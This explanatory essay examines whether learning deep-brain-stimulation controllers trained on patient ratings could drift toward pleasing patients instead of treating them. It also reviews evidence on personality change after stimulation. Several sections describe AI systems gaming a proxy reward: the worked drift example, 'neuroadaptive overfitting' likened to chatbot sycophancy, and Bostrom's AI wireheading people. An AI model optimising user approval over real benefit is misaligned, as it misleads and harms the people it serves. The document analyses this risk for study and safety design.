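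No controller in this trial learned directly from the ratings. But if a team repeatedly keeps the controllers that patients rate highly, it can end up with ones that please patients instead of helping them, much as a breeder can produce tame dogs without training any of them. Nothing suggests that this happened at Duke, where the controllers could adjust only the strength of the current.

In a companion paper on the same kind of trial, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) calculated an overall human score, giving half the weight to patient satisfaction and the rest to hand speed and tremor. For each patient, they compared this score with the brain-signal score across six controllers. The correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.28 to 0.60, below the threshold of about 0.81 for statistical significance with only six controllers, so the two scores may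 have been unrelated.

Even the direction of the relationship between the brain-signal score and the human score is unclear. All four correlations are negative, which the paper explains by the brain-signal score consisting only of penalties. This makes sense if the team entered the penalties as positive amounts. If they entered them as negative scores, the controllers that did better on the brain signal tended to do worse on the human score. The paper mentions that estimates of human feedback might later help to update the controllers, much as chatbots are trained on people's preferences. The software would then learn, in part, to increase the patient's satisfaction.

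There are good reasons to include the patient's opinion in the score. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) used a motorised handle to measure forearm stiffness in two patients at different stimulation frequencies. Stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency each patient could tolerate or the team tested, which was 155 pulses a second for one and 185 for the other. After each change of frequency, the researchers also asked whether the patient preferred the current setting or the previous one. Preferences peaked at 70 and 89 pulses a second, which gave roughly 80% of the greatest relief from stiffness.

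A controller that only reduced stiffness would have given both patients frequencies they did not like. Louie and colleagues suggest that the patients were weighing side effects that the handle could not measure, such as changes in mood or difficulty finding words. The experiment did not use these preferences to control the stimulation, but the team envisages a fully automated loop that would. Such a loop could learn to avoid settings that dull a person's mood, but it could also learn to favour settings that brighten it. The patients also judged each frequency after about five minutes, too soon to notice any effect that takes weeks.

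Doctors already use mood as a guide when choosing stimulation settings. In *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a psychiatrist chose settings for five patients partly by looking for better mood, more energy and less anxiety during the session. The same psychiatrist saw the patients again over the following weeks and months, and so could notice if settings that improved mood had done nothing for the obsessions. For some conditions, such as pain, no measurement can replace the patient's report, because only the patient feels it. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* describes a woman with chronic pain after a stroke, whose team chose settings according to the relief she reported.

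Rao's proposed neural co-processor would learn from behaviour instead. Nobody knows in advance which pattern of stimulation will move a paralysed hand to a cup, so Rao combines two artificial neural networks. The emulator network learns from many examples what movement each pattern produces, and the co-processor network reads brain activity and chooses a pattern. If the hand misses the cup, the training procedure traces the error back through the emulator to calculate how the co-processor should change. The brain also adapts over time, and the connections it strengthens might eventually make the device unnecessary.

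The score here is the distance between the hand and its target, and it doesn't include the person's rating. The idea was untested in animals or people in 2018, and *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) tried it on a computer model of the cortex during grasping. But Rao also suggests that co-processors could restore or augment emotional function. For that use, a designer would have no hand position to measure and might well use the person's ratings as the score. The emulator would then model how stimulation affects ratings, and training would find stimulation patterns that raise them, whether or not they help with the problem the person wanted to solve.

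*Generative AI-Based Closed-Loop fMRI System* (Kasahara, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to steer the mind without an electrode, using a loop between a brain scanner and an image generator. A decoder estimates from the scan how strongly the person is in a chosen mental state, such as fear. The generator then produces a picture meant to strengthen that state, and the decoder's estimate from the next scan is the score for how well it worked. The person rates how strongly sample images affect them only beforehand, so that the system can be tailored to them. During the experiment, the person tries to resist.

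Kasahara and colleagues want to find out how people could defend themselves against a malicious AI, but have not yet reported results. They cite their earlier experiments, in which feedback from a scanner changed people's fear responses, confidence and preferences for faces without their awareness. Nothing in their system would make it drift towards pleasing anyone, because it doesn't measure whether the person is pleased. It could still drift towards pictures that raise the decoder's estimate of a mental state without producing that state, and they warn that inaccurate decoding could take the process in unpredicted directions.

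### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far a controller could drift if it followed ratings alone. Suppose a device has one unit of stimulation to divide. A share x goes to treating the illness, and the rest, 1 − x, lifts the mood of the person who will rate the device:

True benefit = 4√x

Rating = 4√x + 4(1 − x)

The square root gives the treatment diminishing returns, so the first tenth of a unit helps much more than the last. The person can feel the treatment's benefit and includes it in the rating, along with the lift in mood, which in this example does nothing for the illness.

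| Share spent on treatment (x) | True benefit | Lift in mood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.81 | 3.6 | 0.76 | 4.36 |
| 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.44 | 4.64 |
| 0.49 | 2.8 | 2.04 | 4.84 |
| 0.36 | 2.4 | 2.56 | 4.96 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.36 | 4.96 |

The slope of the rating is 2/√x − 4, which is zero when x is 0.25. A controller that starts with treatment only, tries small changes and keeps those that raise the rating will end up at this value. This raises the rating from 4 to 5 but halves the true benefit. At every step, the person would truthfully say they felt better about the device than before.

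Learning from pairwise preferences would have the same result. In the model that Louie and colleagues fitted to their patients' choices, people prefer the setting they value more, with some random error. If one rating point equals one unit of value in that model, the person would prefer the best-rated split to full treatment about 76% of the time.

The last part of the drift, from 0.36 to 0.25, does the most harm for the least gain. It raises the rating by only 0.04 and lowers the benefit by 0.4. A crude controller could not detect such a small gain among noisy ratings and would probably stop earlier, which would leave the person better off. More skilful optimisation therefore makes the result worse here, although it would help if the rating measured benefit.

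A better mood is itself a benefit, and in depression it is a large part of what the patient wants. If the lift were as valuable as the rating implies, the best-rated split would be the best treatment. The example only requires that the person overvalue the lift to some extent. If half of the lift is a real benefit, full treatment is still worth 4 and the best-rated split is worth 3.5, so the controller still leaves the person worse off than full treatment would, but by much less.

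The calculation also suggests basing half the score on the rating and half on an independent measure of the true benefit. The mood term then shrinks to 2(1 − x), and full treatment scores highest. This works only if stimulation can't distort the second measure and if the weights suit how strongly the device can lift mood. With the same weights and a device that could lift mood twice as strongly, the best-scoring split would be 0.25 again.

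### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this kind of failure neuroadaptive overfitting. It occurs when a system adapts to its user in a way that improves a short-term measure, P, while a lasting goal specified in advance, G, gets worse (ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0). In the worked example, the rating rises by 1 and the benefit falls by 2.

The concept covers more than stimulation. A BCI that completes a paralysed person's sentences might become faster and more fluent while its text matches what the person meant less and less. A rehabilitation robot might learn to make an exercise easy, so that the patient finishes it more often but recovers less. In closed-loop stimulation, a symptom might improve immediately while safety or lasting benefit declines. Nagarajan compares the failure to sycophancy in AI systems, which can learn from human feedback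 to please or affirm their users at the expense of the truth.

Two further conditions narrow the definition. The system's assistance policy, or its behaviour in practice, must change over repeated use in response to signals from the user. If an engineer had fixed x at 0.25 from the start, the person would be just as badly off, but Nagarajan would call that over-assistance. The harm must also come from this policy and not merely from misreading the brain. A controller that mistakes sadness for tiredness and stimulates at the wrong moment has a decoding error, which needs a different fix.

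Nagarajan proposes separating the two by giving several assistance policies the same decoded brain signals and comparing the results. This is straightforward for a system that completes sentences, because researchers can run one recording through each version. It is harder with stimulation, because the first burst changes the brain. Two policies that started with the same signals will soon receive different ones, so researchers would have to compare them over many sessions or many patients.

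Other proposed tests suit an implant better. Researchers could compare a fixed policy with one that maximises immediate performance and one that holds back when uncertain, tracking both the short-term measure and the lasting goal under each. They could also increase the assistance in steps to find the point at which more stops helping, or reduce it to see how much of the improvement remains. A comparison group would be essential in a disease that gets worse with time. If a Parkinson's patient's satisfaction rises over a year while their walking deteriorates, the disease may have caused the decline in walking.

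Nagarajan suggests a supervisory layer that lets the system act quickly when the person's intention is clear and little is at stake, and otherwise makes it slow down, ask for confirmation or return control. For stimulation, the paper recommends cautious updates, safe default settings and oversight by clinicians. Asking for confirmation would help less with an implant than with a sentence on a screen, because a person cannot usefully confirm a burst of stimulation they can't feel.

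The paper presents a framework without experiments, and nobody has yet shown that a brain device has overfitted in this sense. The definition is still useful because researchers who apply it must name the lasting goal before they see the results. But they could still choose a poor goal. If they chose "the patient is still satisfied after a year", the short-term and long-term measures would both come from the brain that the device had been stimulating, so both could rise even if the device wasn't helping the patient.

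### Machines told to make people happy

Philosophers described an extreme version of this problem before anyone tested learning controllers in patients. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop", according to a summary on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute.

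Bostrom called this perverse instantiation. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines it as satisfying an AI's goal in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. The summary in *Superintelligence 12* says an AI could produce smiles by acting on muscles or brain chemicals, bypassing the things that usually make people happy. In these stories the AI is not trying to harm anyone and its designers mean well, but each new rule they add blocks only the trick they have just thought of.

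The bliss loop is a case of wireheading, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* also uses the term more broadly, for any method that maximises a good feeling without achieving what people value. It cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a wrongly designed AI would prefer to wirehead people because this is much easier than fulfilling their values. It also notes that stimulation might produce wanting without liking, in Berridge's terms. A controller scored on how often its user asked for more current could succeed without giving any pleasure.

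A brain implant makes Bostrom's story less far-fetched, because a surgeon has already put the electrodes in the user's head and the AI doesn't have to find a way to do it. Bostrom's AI goes straight to the most extreme solution, but a learning controller would move in small steps and might settle at a compromise. The best-rated split in the worked example still uses a quarter of the current to treat the illness. The person gets some real treatment, functions normally and has much less reason for suspicion than someone in permanent bliss.

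### Why today's controllers have little room to drift

These arguments concern what a capable controller could do with a badly chosen score, and existing controllers can do very little. At Duke, the software chose one number every two seconds, within a range that doctors considered safe, and clinicians screened each controller before it reached a patient. Its target was beta activity, which is harder to game than a person's opinion. *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) describes an even simpler learner, which sets only the frequency and strength of the pulses. It was tested in a computer model and judged by beta activity and energy use. In that design the patient's opinion restrains the controller, because a report of discomfort can make it change its settings.

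*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies published from 2000 to 2025, including 73 on stimulation that adapts automatically. None of the systems had reached routine clinical use, and clinicians had the final say over treatment. Limits on what a system may try can also improve results. In one study of dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions, a search method designed to avoid harmful settings reduced side effects from 12% to 5%.

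This is a strong reply to the claim that current Parkinson's devices secretly act to please their users, but it is less reassuring in general, partly because a physiological target is also a proxy. In the computer model used to test the bandit algorithm, beta activity measured about 348,000 units in a healthy brain and 896,000 in one with Parkinson's. The algorithm reduced it to about 190,000, little more than half the healthy level, and the paper counts this as better suppression than a rival method that reached 336,000. A simulation can't show whether such a low level would harm a patient, but a score that always rewards less beta activity also rewards pushing it below the healthy level.

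There is also little evidence on slow drift. Only six of the 73 studies of adaptive stimulation tested whether their methods kept working over time. The signals change as the disease progresses, medication wears off and tissue around the electrodes reacts. In one study, the accuracy of software that recognised sleep from brain recordings fell from 92% to 76% across nights. Such changes could stop a physiological signal from reflecting the patient's health even if the controller stayed the same. They also give engineers a good reason to let controllers keep learning.

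Several of today's limits would therefore loosen as controllers improved:

- The number of settings would grow. Newer electrodes can direct current to one side, and Souei and colleagues note that they offer far too many combinations for doctors to try by hand. A controller that can choose among many sites has more chance of finding one that lifts ratings without treating the illness.
- Doctors would do less of the tuning. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) describes a learning agent, trained on a model of the brain, that would then adapt to each patient with no further tuning by a neurologist. If it learned continuously, nobody could screen each new version before it acted, as clinicians did between visits at Duke.
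- Ratings would play a larger part, especially outside movement disorders. Parkinson's disease offers tremor, stiffness and beta activity as targets. In depression, even a brain signal like Sarah's goes back to the patient's own mood ratings.
- Human oversight could become a formality. Souei and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may accept a confident recommendation at face value and gradually lose the experience they need to question it.

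The cap on current strength is the limit most likely to remain in place, because doctors will always need to prevent side effects. But it would not have stopped the drift in the worked example, where the controller used exactly one unit of stimulation throughout and changed only what the stimulation was for.

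## Whether people notice lasting changes in themselves

The controller in the worked example halved a treatment's benefit in steps so small that its user never had a clear moment to notice the loss. Nobody has tried this on a patient, but people with Parkinson's disease have lived with deep brain stimulation for years, and researchers have asked them and their families whether they have changed. The patients' electrodes usually sit in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure a few millimetres across that helps to control movement. Surgeons aim for its motor region, but current can spread to neighbouring regions that contribute to emotion and thinking.

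### What patients and their relatives report

Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, looked back at 48 patients who had this operation in Tel Aviv. Patients and relatives rated the patient's apathy, lack of restraint and trouble with planning on the Frontal Lobe Personality Scale. Their ratings were similar before surgery. About 16 months after it, the patients' average total rating of themselves had worsened by 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the relatives' average total rating of them had worsened by 11.7 points.

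The figures behind this apparently large gap are inconsistent. The p-values for the relatives' ratings lie between 0.052 and 0.068 in one passage, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but below it in another. The relatives' three subscales worsened by 4.86, 4.85 and 4.86 points, which total about 14.6, not 11.7. The paper also says that clinicians saw more decline than patients did, but the p-values it gives for this match those for a different rating, of how clearly the patient spoke. On that rating, the patients' own scores fell by more than the clinicians' (0.56 points against 0.33). The clinicians' opinion is therefore probably evidence about speech rather than personality.

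Other tests suggest that the relatives were right about some decline. Patients scored 11.8 points lower at finding words that begin with a given letter (p < 0.0001) and did worse at a card-sorting task that requires flexible thinking. Both abilities depend heavily on the frontal lobes. These results do not prove that the current caused the decline, because the study had no comparison group, the disease had had more than a year to progress, and doctors had cut the patients' medication by over a third. All the patients and relatives considered the declines tolerable given how much else had improved, so the patients were not simply denying that anything had got worse.

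*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) is often cited as showing that relatives see a loss of forethought that patients miss. The study followed 40 patients in Oslo from before surgery until three months after it, but only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed the impulsiveness questionnaire both times because it was introduced partway through. Relatives' average rating of how much the patients acted without thinking ahead rose by 3.1 points (p = 0.027). The patients' average rating of themselves also rose, by 1.3 points, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.229).

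This doesn't show that the relatives noticed more than the patients. The difference between the two changes is 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the groups are treated as independent, and Pham and colleagues found no significant overall difference between patients' and relatives' ratings. They also made many comparisons without correcting for the number. This questionnaire alone required eight tests, and eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time even if nobody had changed. On another questionnaire, the patients described themselves as less persistent than before surgery (p = 0.006), a change their relatives weren't asked about. That result remains significant after correction for the seven traits the questionnaire measured.

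For *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014) interviewed patients and caregivers in Cologne as well as using questionnaires. The standard scales did not adequately reflect the changes that patients described. A year after surgery, 6 of 27 patients and 10 of 23 caregivers said that the patient's personality had changed. The gap between patients and caregivers could again be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in Tel Aviv and Oslo, and the three results together are better evidence than any one alone. In their review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) conclude that such changes are often more evident to caregivers than to patients.

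Patients and their relatives sometimes largely agree, though, about how the patient has changed. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with stimulators, and one close relative of each, which of 44 characteristics had increased or decreased in the patient since treatment began. Twelve patients and 13 relatives thought the patient had become less outgoing, and 11 patients and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more anxious and emotionally unstable. They disagreed significantly only about agreeableness (p = 0.008). Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so (the paper's abstract gives four). Self-reports may be least reliable for this trait, because a person can feel more warmly towards others and still be harder to live with.

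### Living with someone who has changed

*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) combined nine interview studies covering 117 caregivers, most of them partners. Many felt unprepared for changes in the patient's behaviour, worried about them and struggled to explain them. One study focused on ten patients in whom stimulation had caused psychiatric symptoms. They and their spouses had received information before the operation but still felt unprepared for the consequences.

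Some families describe the opposite experience. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, interviewed 11 people with Parkinson's and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after stimulation. Some said the treatment had brought the old self back. The researchers also point out that a change can disappear when doctors reprogram the device. A single follow-up visit could therefore miss a month of reckless spending that ended the week before.

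The same group later studied six patients who had stimulation for depression, and five caregivers. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, describe a man they call Christopher, who had worried before surgery that he might emerge like Jekyll and Hyde, with different values. Nine months or more after stimulation began, he was sure he was the person he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver agreed that he was more like the Christopher she had known. But she had learned which of his opinions not to question, and she found him "just a little bit more self-centred", which she blamed on his long illness.

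Two patients in this study felt that their former selves had returned, and others noticed only glimpses of them. The caregivers were generally less emphatic, because they still saw habits that had developed during the depression. But one patient noticed a change for the worse in herself. During manic episodes that followed adjustments to the stimulation, she told her caregiver that she did not feel like herself and had done things that were out of character. These episodes were brief and unlike her usual behaviour, which probably made them easier to recognise than a gradual increase in self-centredness.

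### Drugs that change what people want

Dopamine agonists, the drugs that Berridge linked to compulsive gambling, shopping and sex, provide a natural experiment on a much larger scale. They act on the reward system for months or years, and doctors do not prescribe them to change what people want. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 349 studies of these and related drugs. Most estimates of the share of patients who develop compulsive behaviour fall between 15% and 35%, although they range from about 6% in some East Asian groups to over 50% elsewhere. The median figures were 7.9% for compulsive sexual behaviour, 7.2% for shopping and 3.9% for gambling.

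These are mostly measurements at a single point in time, and more people are affected as time passes. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study that found these disorders in 17% of Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists, and a longer one in which over half had them at some point within five years. Parkinson's disease can itself affect self-awareness, but it cannot fully explain the compulsions, because people who take the drugs for restless legs or pituitary disorders develop them too.

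Doctors were slow to notice the link. Staubo and colleagues date its first publication to 2006, several years after the newer dopamine agonists came into use. That date seems slightly late, since the review by Wolfschlag and colleagues includes relevant studies from 2003 onwards, but there was still a delay. Nobody is sure why, but one likely reason is that many people who take no drug also gamble or shop too much, so neither the patient nor the doctor has a particular reason to suspect the prescription.

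*True vignettes*, a 2026 collection of cases, describes a woman on a dopamine agonist who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners when she went to buy one. She bought a second so that she would not have to carry the first up and down the stairs, then one for her son and a small handheld one. She had a sensible reason for each purchase, but she found her interest bizarre and told her doctor about it, perhaps because it was so unusual. She might never have mentioned a more common interest, such as gardening, even if the same drug had caused it.

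Many patients don't report such behaviour. In a Swiss study covered by the review, relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves. If the relatives were always right, fewer than a third of the affected patients reported it. In a Swedish study, 49% of patients with compulsive behaviours had told a doctor, and in a Danish one only 5% to 26% had told healthcare staff or relatives. Patients who don't report a behaviour may still have noticed it. Someone who hides his gambling, for example, may be ashamed, or afraid that his doctor will take away a drug that lets him move. The percentages also don't show how many patients had connected the behaviour with the drug before anyone told them of the link, which is the closest equivalent to recognising an implant's influence.

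Relatives often bring cases to a doctor's attention. Wolfschlag and colleagues report that most relatives receive no warning of the risk and have to contact the doctor themselves to get the medication changed. By then, the relatives may already be paying off debts or managing the patient's money. Asking patients specific questions also helps identify cases. Staubo and colleagues cite a comparison in which few patients mentioned these problems unprompted, but structured interviews uncovered more of them.

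Their own study gives a reason not to rely on relatives alone. They recruited Parkinson's patients in Norway and Sweden who were taking one of two dopamine agonists. Forty-two patients and their caregivers separately completed two questionnaires on compulsive behaviour. Average totals on the main questionnaire were almost identical (8.7 for patients and 8.4 for caregivers), but individual pairs often disagreed. Twenty patients gave themselves a higher total than their caregiver did, and 17 gave a lower one. The difference within a pair could be expected to range from about 19 points in one direction to 20 in the other.

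Six of the 42 patients passed the threshold for at least one disorder according to the patient or the caregiver. Both reported the problem in two cases, only the caregiver in one, and only the patient in three, all of which involved sexual behaviour. Asking only the patients would therefore have found five of the six cases, compared with three from asking only the caregivers. This contradicts the older Swiss finding. The Swiss patients had been ill for longer, about 12 years on average against fewer than eight, and Staubo and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of the risk may also have made recent patients more likely to report problems. They speculate that people with the worst problems hide them from their caregivers, in which case a confidential questionnaire may reveal more than a spouse can.

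### The dispute over personality change

Well before there was much data, philosophers began to write about whether DBS alters who a person is. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen called this literature a bubble, arguing that theoretical papers had multiplied while original studies of patients remained scarce. In their reply to critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), they add that unfounded fears can do harm. Someone who refuses an implant because of an exaggerated claim may lose years of relief from a severe illness. They still regard unwanted changes as a serious ethical concern, and want better instruments to measure them and to find out whether DBS alone is responsible.

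Their complaint about the literature still applies. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, included 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, ten were interview studies and only two reported original quantitative data. A review of ethics papers will naturally include more argument than measurement, but the clinical studies of patients and relatives are also small and mostly lack control groups.

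Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that ethical claims should match the evidence, but argue that even the trial designs Gilbert and colleagues want may be unable to show whether DBS directly changes personality. An operation that relieves a tremor can also change someone's job, marriage and confidence, which can change how they behave even if the current doesn't act on personality. In Oslo, the proportion of patients taking dopamine agonists fell from 92.5% to 45% after surgery. Since those drugs promote impulsiveness, Pham and colleagues think stimulation is the likelier cause of the increase in impulsiveness that patients' relatives saw. Apathy, however, could appear because a patient is taking less of a drug that strengthens motivation.

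Besides patients with stimulators, Scharfenort and colleagues' study included 15 who received a Parkinson's drug through a pump into the intestine. Ten of these patients thought they had become less conscientious, and 11 relatives agreed. Eleven relatives also saw more anxiety and emotional instability. The two groups are not closely matched, as the typical pump patient had started treatment only six months earlier and the typical DBS patient four years earlier. Still, families reported similar changes in patients without brain stimulation, and the progress of the disease could account for some of them.

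Relatives have their own stake in the outcome, which can bias what they report. Cavallieri and colleagues report that 17 of 24 marriages in one study of Parkinson's patients had conflict after surgery, and that in another study more than half of the caregivers considered the outcome unfavourable for themselves a year later. In the depression study, a husband who had made all the decisions for about ten years admitted that he might find it hard to stop. After the treatment his wife was more independent, and he was still working out his own place in the marriage. Someone in his position could easily describe a patient's recovered will as stubbornness. A caregiver who is exhausted, or who badly wants the operation to have worked, could make the opposite mistake and describe a harmful change as recovery.

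The two sides may also mean different things by "personality". *Becoming more oneself?*, a paper on patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a broad definition that includes even basic sensation and movement. By that definition, stopping a tremor changes someone's personality. Under a narrower definition, a patient who becomes sociable again after a decade of depression has regained their personality rather than changed it. Several of the interviewed patients saw it this way.

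If a patient and a relative mean the same thing and still disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a third source may help show which. The word-finding test in Tel Aviv supported the relatives' impression of a decline in thinking, and a bank statement can show whether someone is spending more. It is harder to think of a record that would show whether Christopher had become more self-centred.

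### What makes a slow change noticeable

A calculation shows why the speed of a change affects whether people notice it. Suppose a person's interest in shopping varies randomly from day to day, and a device also increases it by a fiftieth of a standard deviation each day. If they compare today with yesterday and guess which day their interest was stronger, they will be right only 51% of the time. After 100 days, the device has raised their interest by two standard deviations. If they could accurately recall a day from before the drift began and compare it with today, they would be right 92% of the time.

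People probably compare today with a sense of what has been normal lately, rather than doing either of these. If that sense is an average of the past 30 days, it lags behind the drift by about two weeks, and the gap stays at 0.31 standard deviations. The person would be right 62% of the time after two months and no more often after two years, because their idea of normal keeps moving too. A controller that changed someone slowly enough could keep their accuracy this low indefinitely, provided nothing interrupted the drift.

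People can compare themselves with how they were before much more easily when the change is sudden. Mr. B. could connect his liking for Johnny Cash with his stimulator because he had repeatedly gone back to the Rolling Stones when its batteries ran out. Patients on dopamine agonists can notice a similar contrast when a doctor reduces the dose. Without an interruption, patients have to rely on memory, and after a long illness they and their families may not remember what the patient was like before it. One caregiver in the depression study said before the operation that it was hard to remember what his wife's personality had been. Another said afterwards that he had forgotten what the real Fiona was like, and he did not blame the device for his forgetting. Notes, messages or recordings from before treatment could show what neither the patient nor the family can remember, although in these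 cases the illness had begun years before anyone thought of an implant.

A warning can help people notice a change in themselves by telling them what to look for. A patient who has heard that a drug can cause compulsive shopping has a reason to check whether they are buying more than they used to, and to suspect the drug if they are. The warning has to be specific, since "you may feel different" could describe almost any change. Warnings can also cause false alarms, as happened with the volunteers who believed that a machine was putting numbers into their heads. Doctors can warn only about effects they know of, so the first patients to take the newer dopamine agonists could not have received a useful warning. The same would be true of the first users of a controller that found a new way to influence them.

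Finally, someone must be in a position to see the change. Only 42 of the 100 patients in the Scandinavian project had complete answers from a caregiver, partly because some lived alone. One of the depression patients had no caregiver, and doctors made all adjustments to the device in hospital. The patient said one setting had affected their thinking in a way that would have made it difficult to correct the setting without help. A spouse's idea of normal can shift along with the patient's, so the spouse may miss a gradual change. A brother who visits twice a year sees six months of change at once, but he sees the patient for only a few days, when the patient may be on their best behaviour.

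## When stimulation changes the judgement used to assess it

A spouse can miss a gradual change in the patient, but the patient has the added problem of judging it with the brain that is being stimulated. Current that makes someone feel that life is going well may also make them feel that the treatment is going well, so they may praise it whether or not it helps them.

If 90% of people would say "this helps me" with a beneficial device, and 90% would also say it with a device that only makes them euphoric, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish between the two devices. It is still evidence against a device that does nothing or causes pain, since fewer people would say it about one of those.

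The ratio is exactly 1 only if every bad device also alters its user's judgement, and many would not. Suppose that people with sound judgement would call a bad device helpful 10% of the time, and that people whose judgement it has altered would do so 90% of the time. If p is the probability that a bad device alters judgement, the ratio in favour of a good device is:

Likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.8p)

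When p is 0, the ratio is 9 and the person's opinion is good evidence. The ratio falls to 5 when p is 0.1, to 1.8 when p is 0.5 and to 1 when p is 1. The value of p would be low for an electrode that affects only movement and higher for one in the reward system. It could be close to 1 for a controller that has learned from its user's ratings, because such a controller keeps whatever settings its user approves of.

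Whether a treatment appears to work can depend on what the patient is asked. The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a newspaper in 2007 about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) whose compulsions had not diminished after surgery. At one stimulation setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she begged him to leave it alone because she finally felt well. He switched the device off and told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. If she had been asked only how she felt, the treatment would have seemed to be working, even though the time she spent on her compulsions would have shown that it was not.

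A setting can also help without producing any immediate pleasure. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Beydler, Katzell and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who had had severe OCD for about 35 years. Her doctors tried all eight contacts on her electrodes, looking for a smile or a moment of euphoria as a sign of a good setting, but found only nausea and hot flushes. They had to choose a setting without this sign. Months later she reported spending four or five fewer hours a day on compulsions and feeling "like myself, minus the OCD". Both were self-reports, but another person in the house could have timed her compulsions.

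### Patients who complain of being too happy

Some patients complain of euphoria from stimulation, so feeling it doesn't always make people approve of it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published in 2012. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for OCD and severe anxiety. After his battery was due for replacement, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

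At 1 volt the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts he rated them 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks.

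Synofzik refused. He argued that a person's mood should have room to rise and fall, so that good events can still feel good. He and his colleagues did not think it wrong in principle to make someone happier with an electrode, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit the patient. The man gave in, came to check-ups for a short time and then disappeared. His request could not settle the disagreement, because he would probably have made it whether or not 4 volts was good for him.

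*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history whose insight came and went. About 15 minutes after a change of settings, he became agitated and talkative, jumped up and told a member of staff, "I was going to trick you!" He could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise that he was being impulsive. The staff reduced the current and he improved. After he went home, he was still impulsive and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. This time his behaviour troubled him. He said he was doing things he both wanted and did not want to do, and he went to a local neurologist, who changed the settings again.

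Two weeks later the team repeated the experiment and filmed it. The man filled in a mood questionnaire on which lower scores mean a better mood. He scored 51 at his usual settings and 43 after the team raised the current on the right side. When they added a contact on the left, his score dropped to −4, which would be by far the best result for a controller judged on this questionnaire. He felt ecstatic, paced about, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Yet he rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, compared with 2 or 3 at the start.

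Coutinho and colleagues report that 4% to 15% of Parkinson's patients with electrodes in this region have such elevated moods. Nobody knows how many of those affected complain. Suppose that 30% of people with a euphoria-inducing device would say they were too happy, compared with 1% of people with a good one. A complaint would then be 30 times as likely with the euphoria-inducing device, and would raise the probability that the person has one from 50% to 97%. The absence of a complaint would be only 1.4 times as likely with the good device (0.99/0.70), and would raise the probability that the device is good from 50% to 59%.

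Complaints are also most useful when the device has fixed settings. The German patient complained at 5 volts because Synofzik had gone past the most pleasant setting. A controller that learned from his ratings would record the complaint as a bad result and go back to about 4 volts, where he had nothing to complain about. After a few such corrections, hardly any of its users would say they were too happy, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the lack of complaints.

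### A choice made without stimulation

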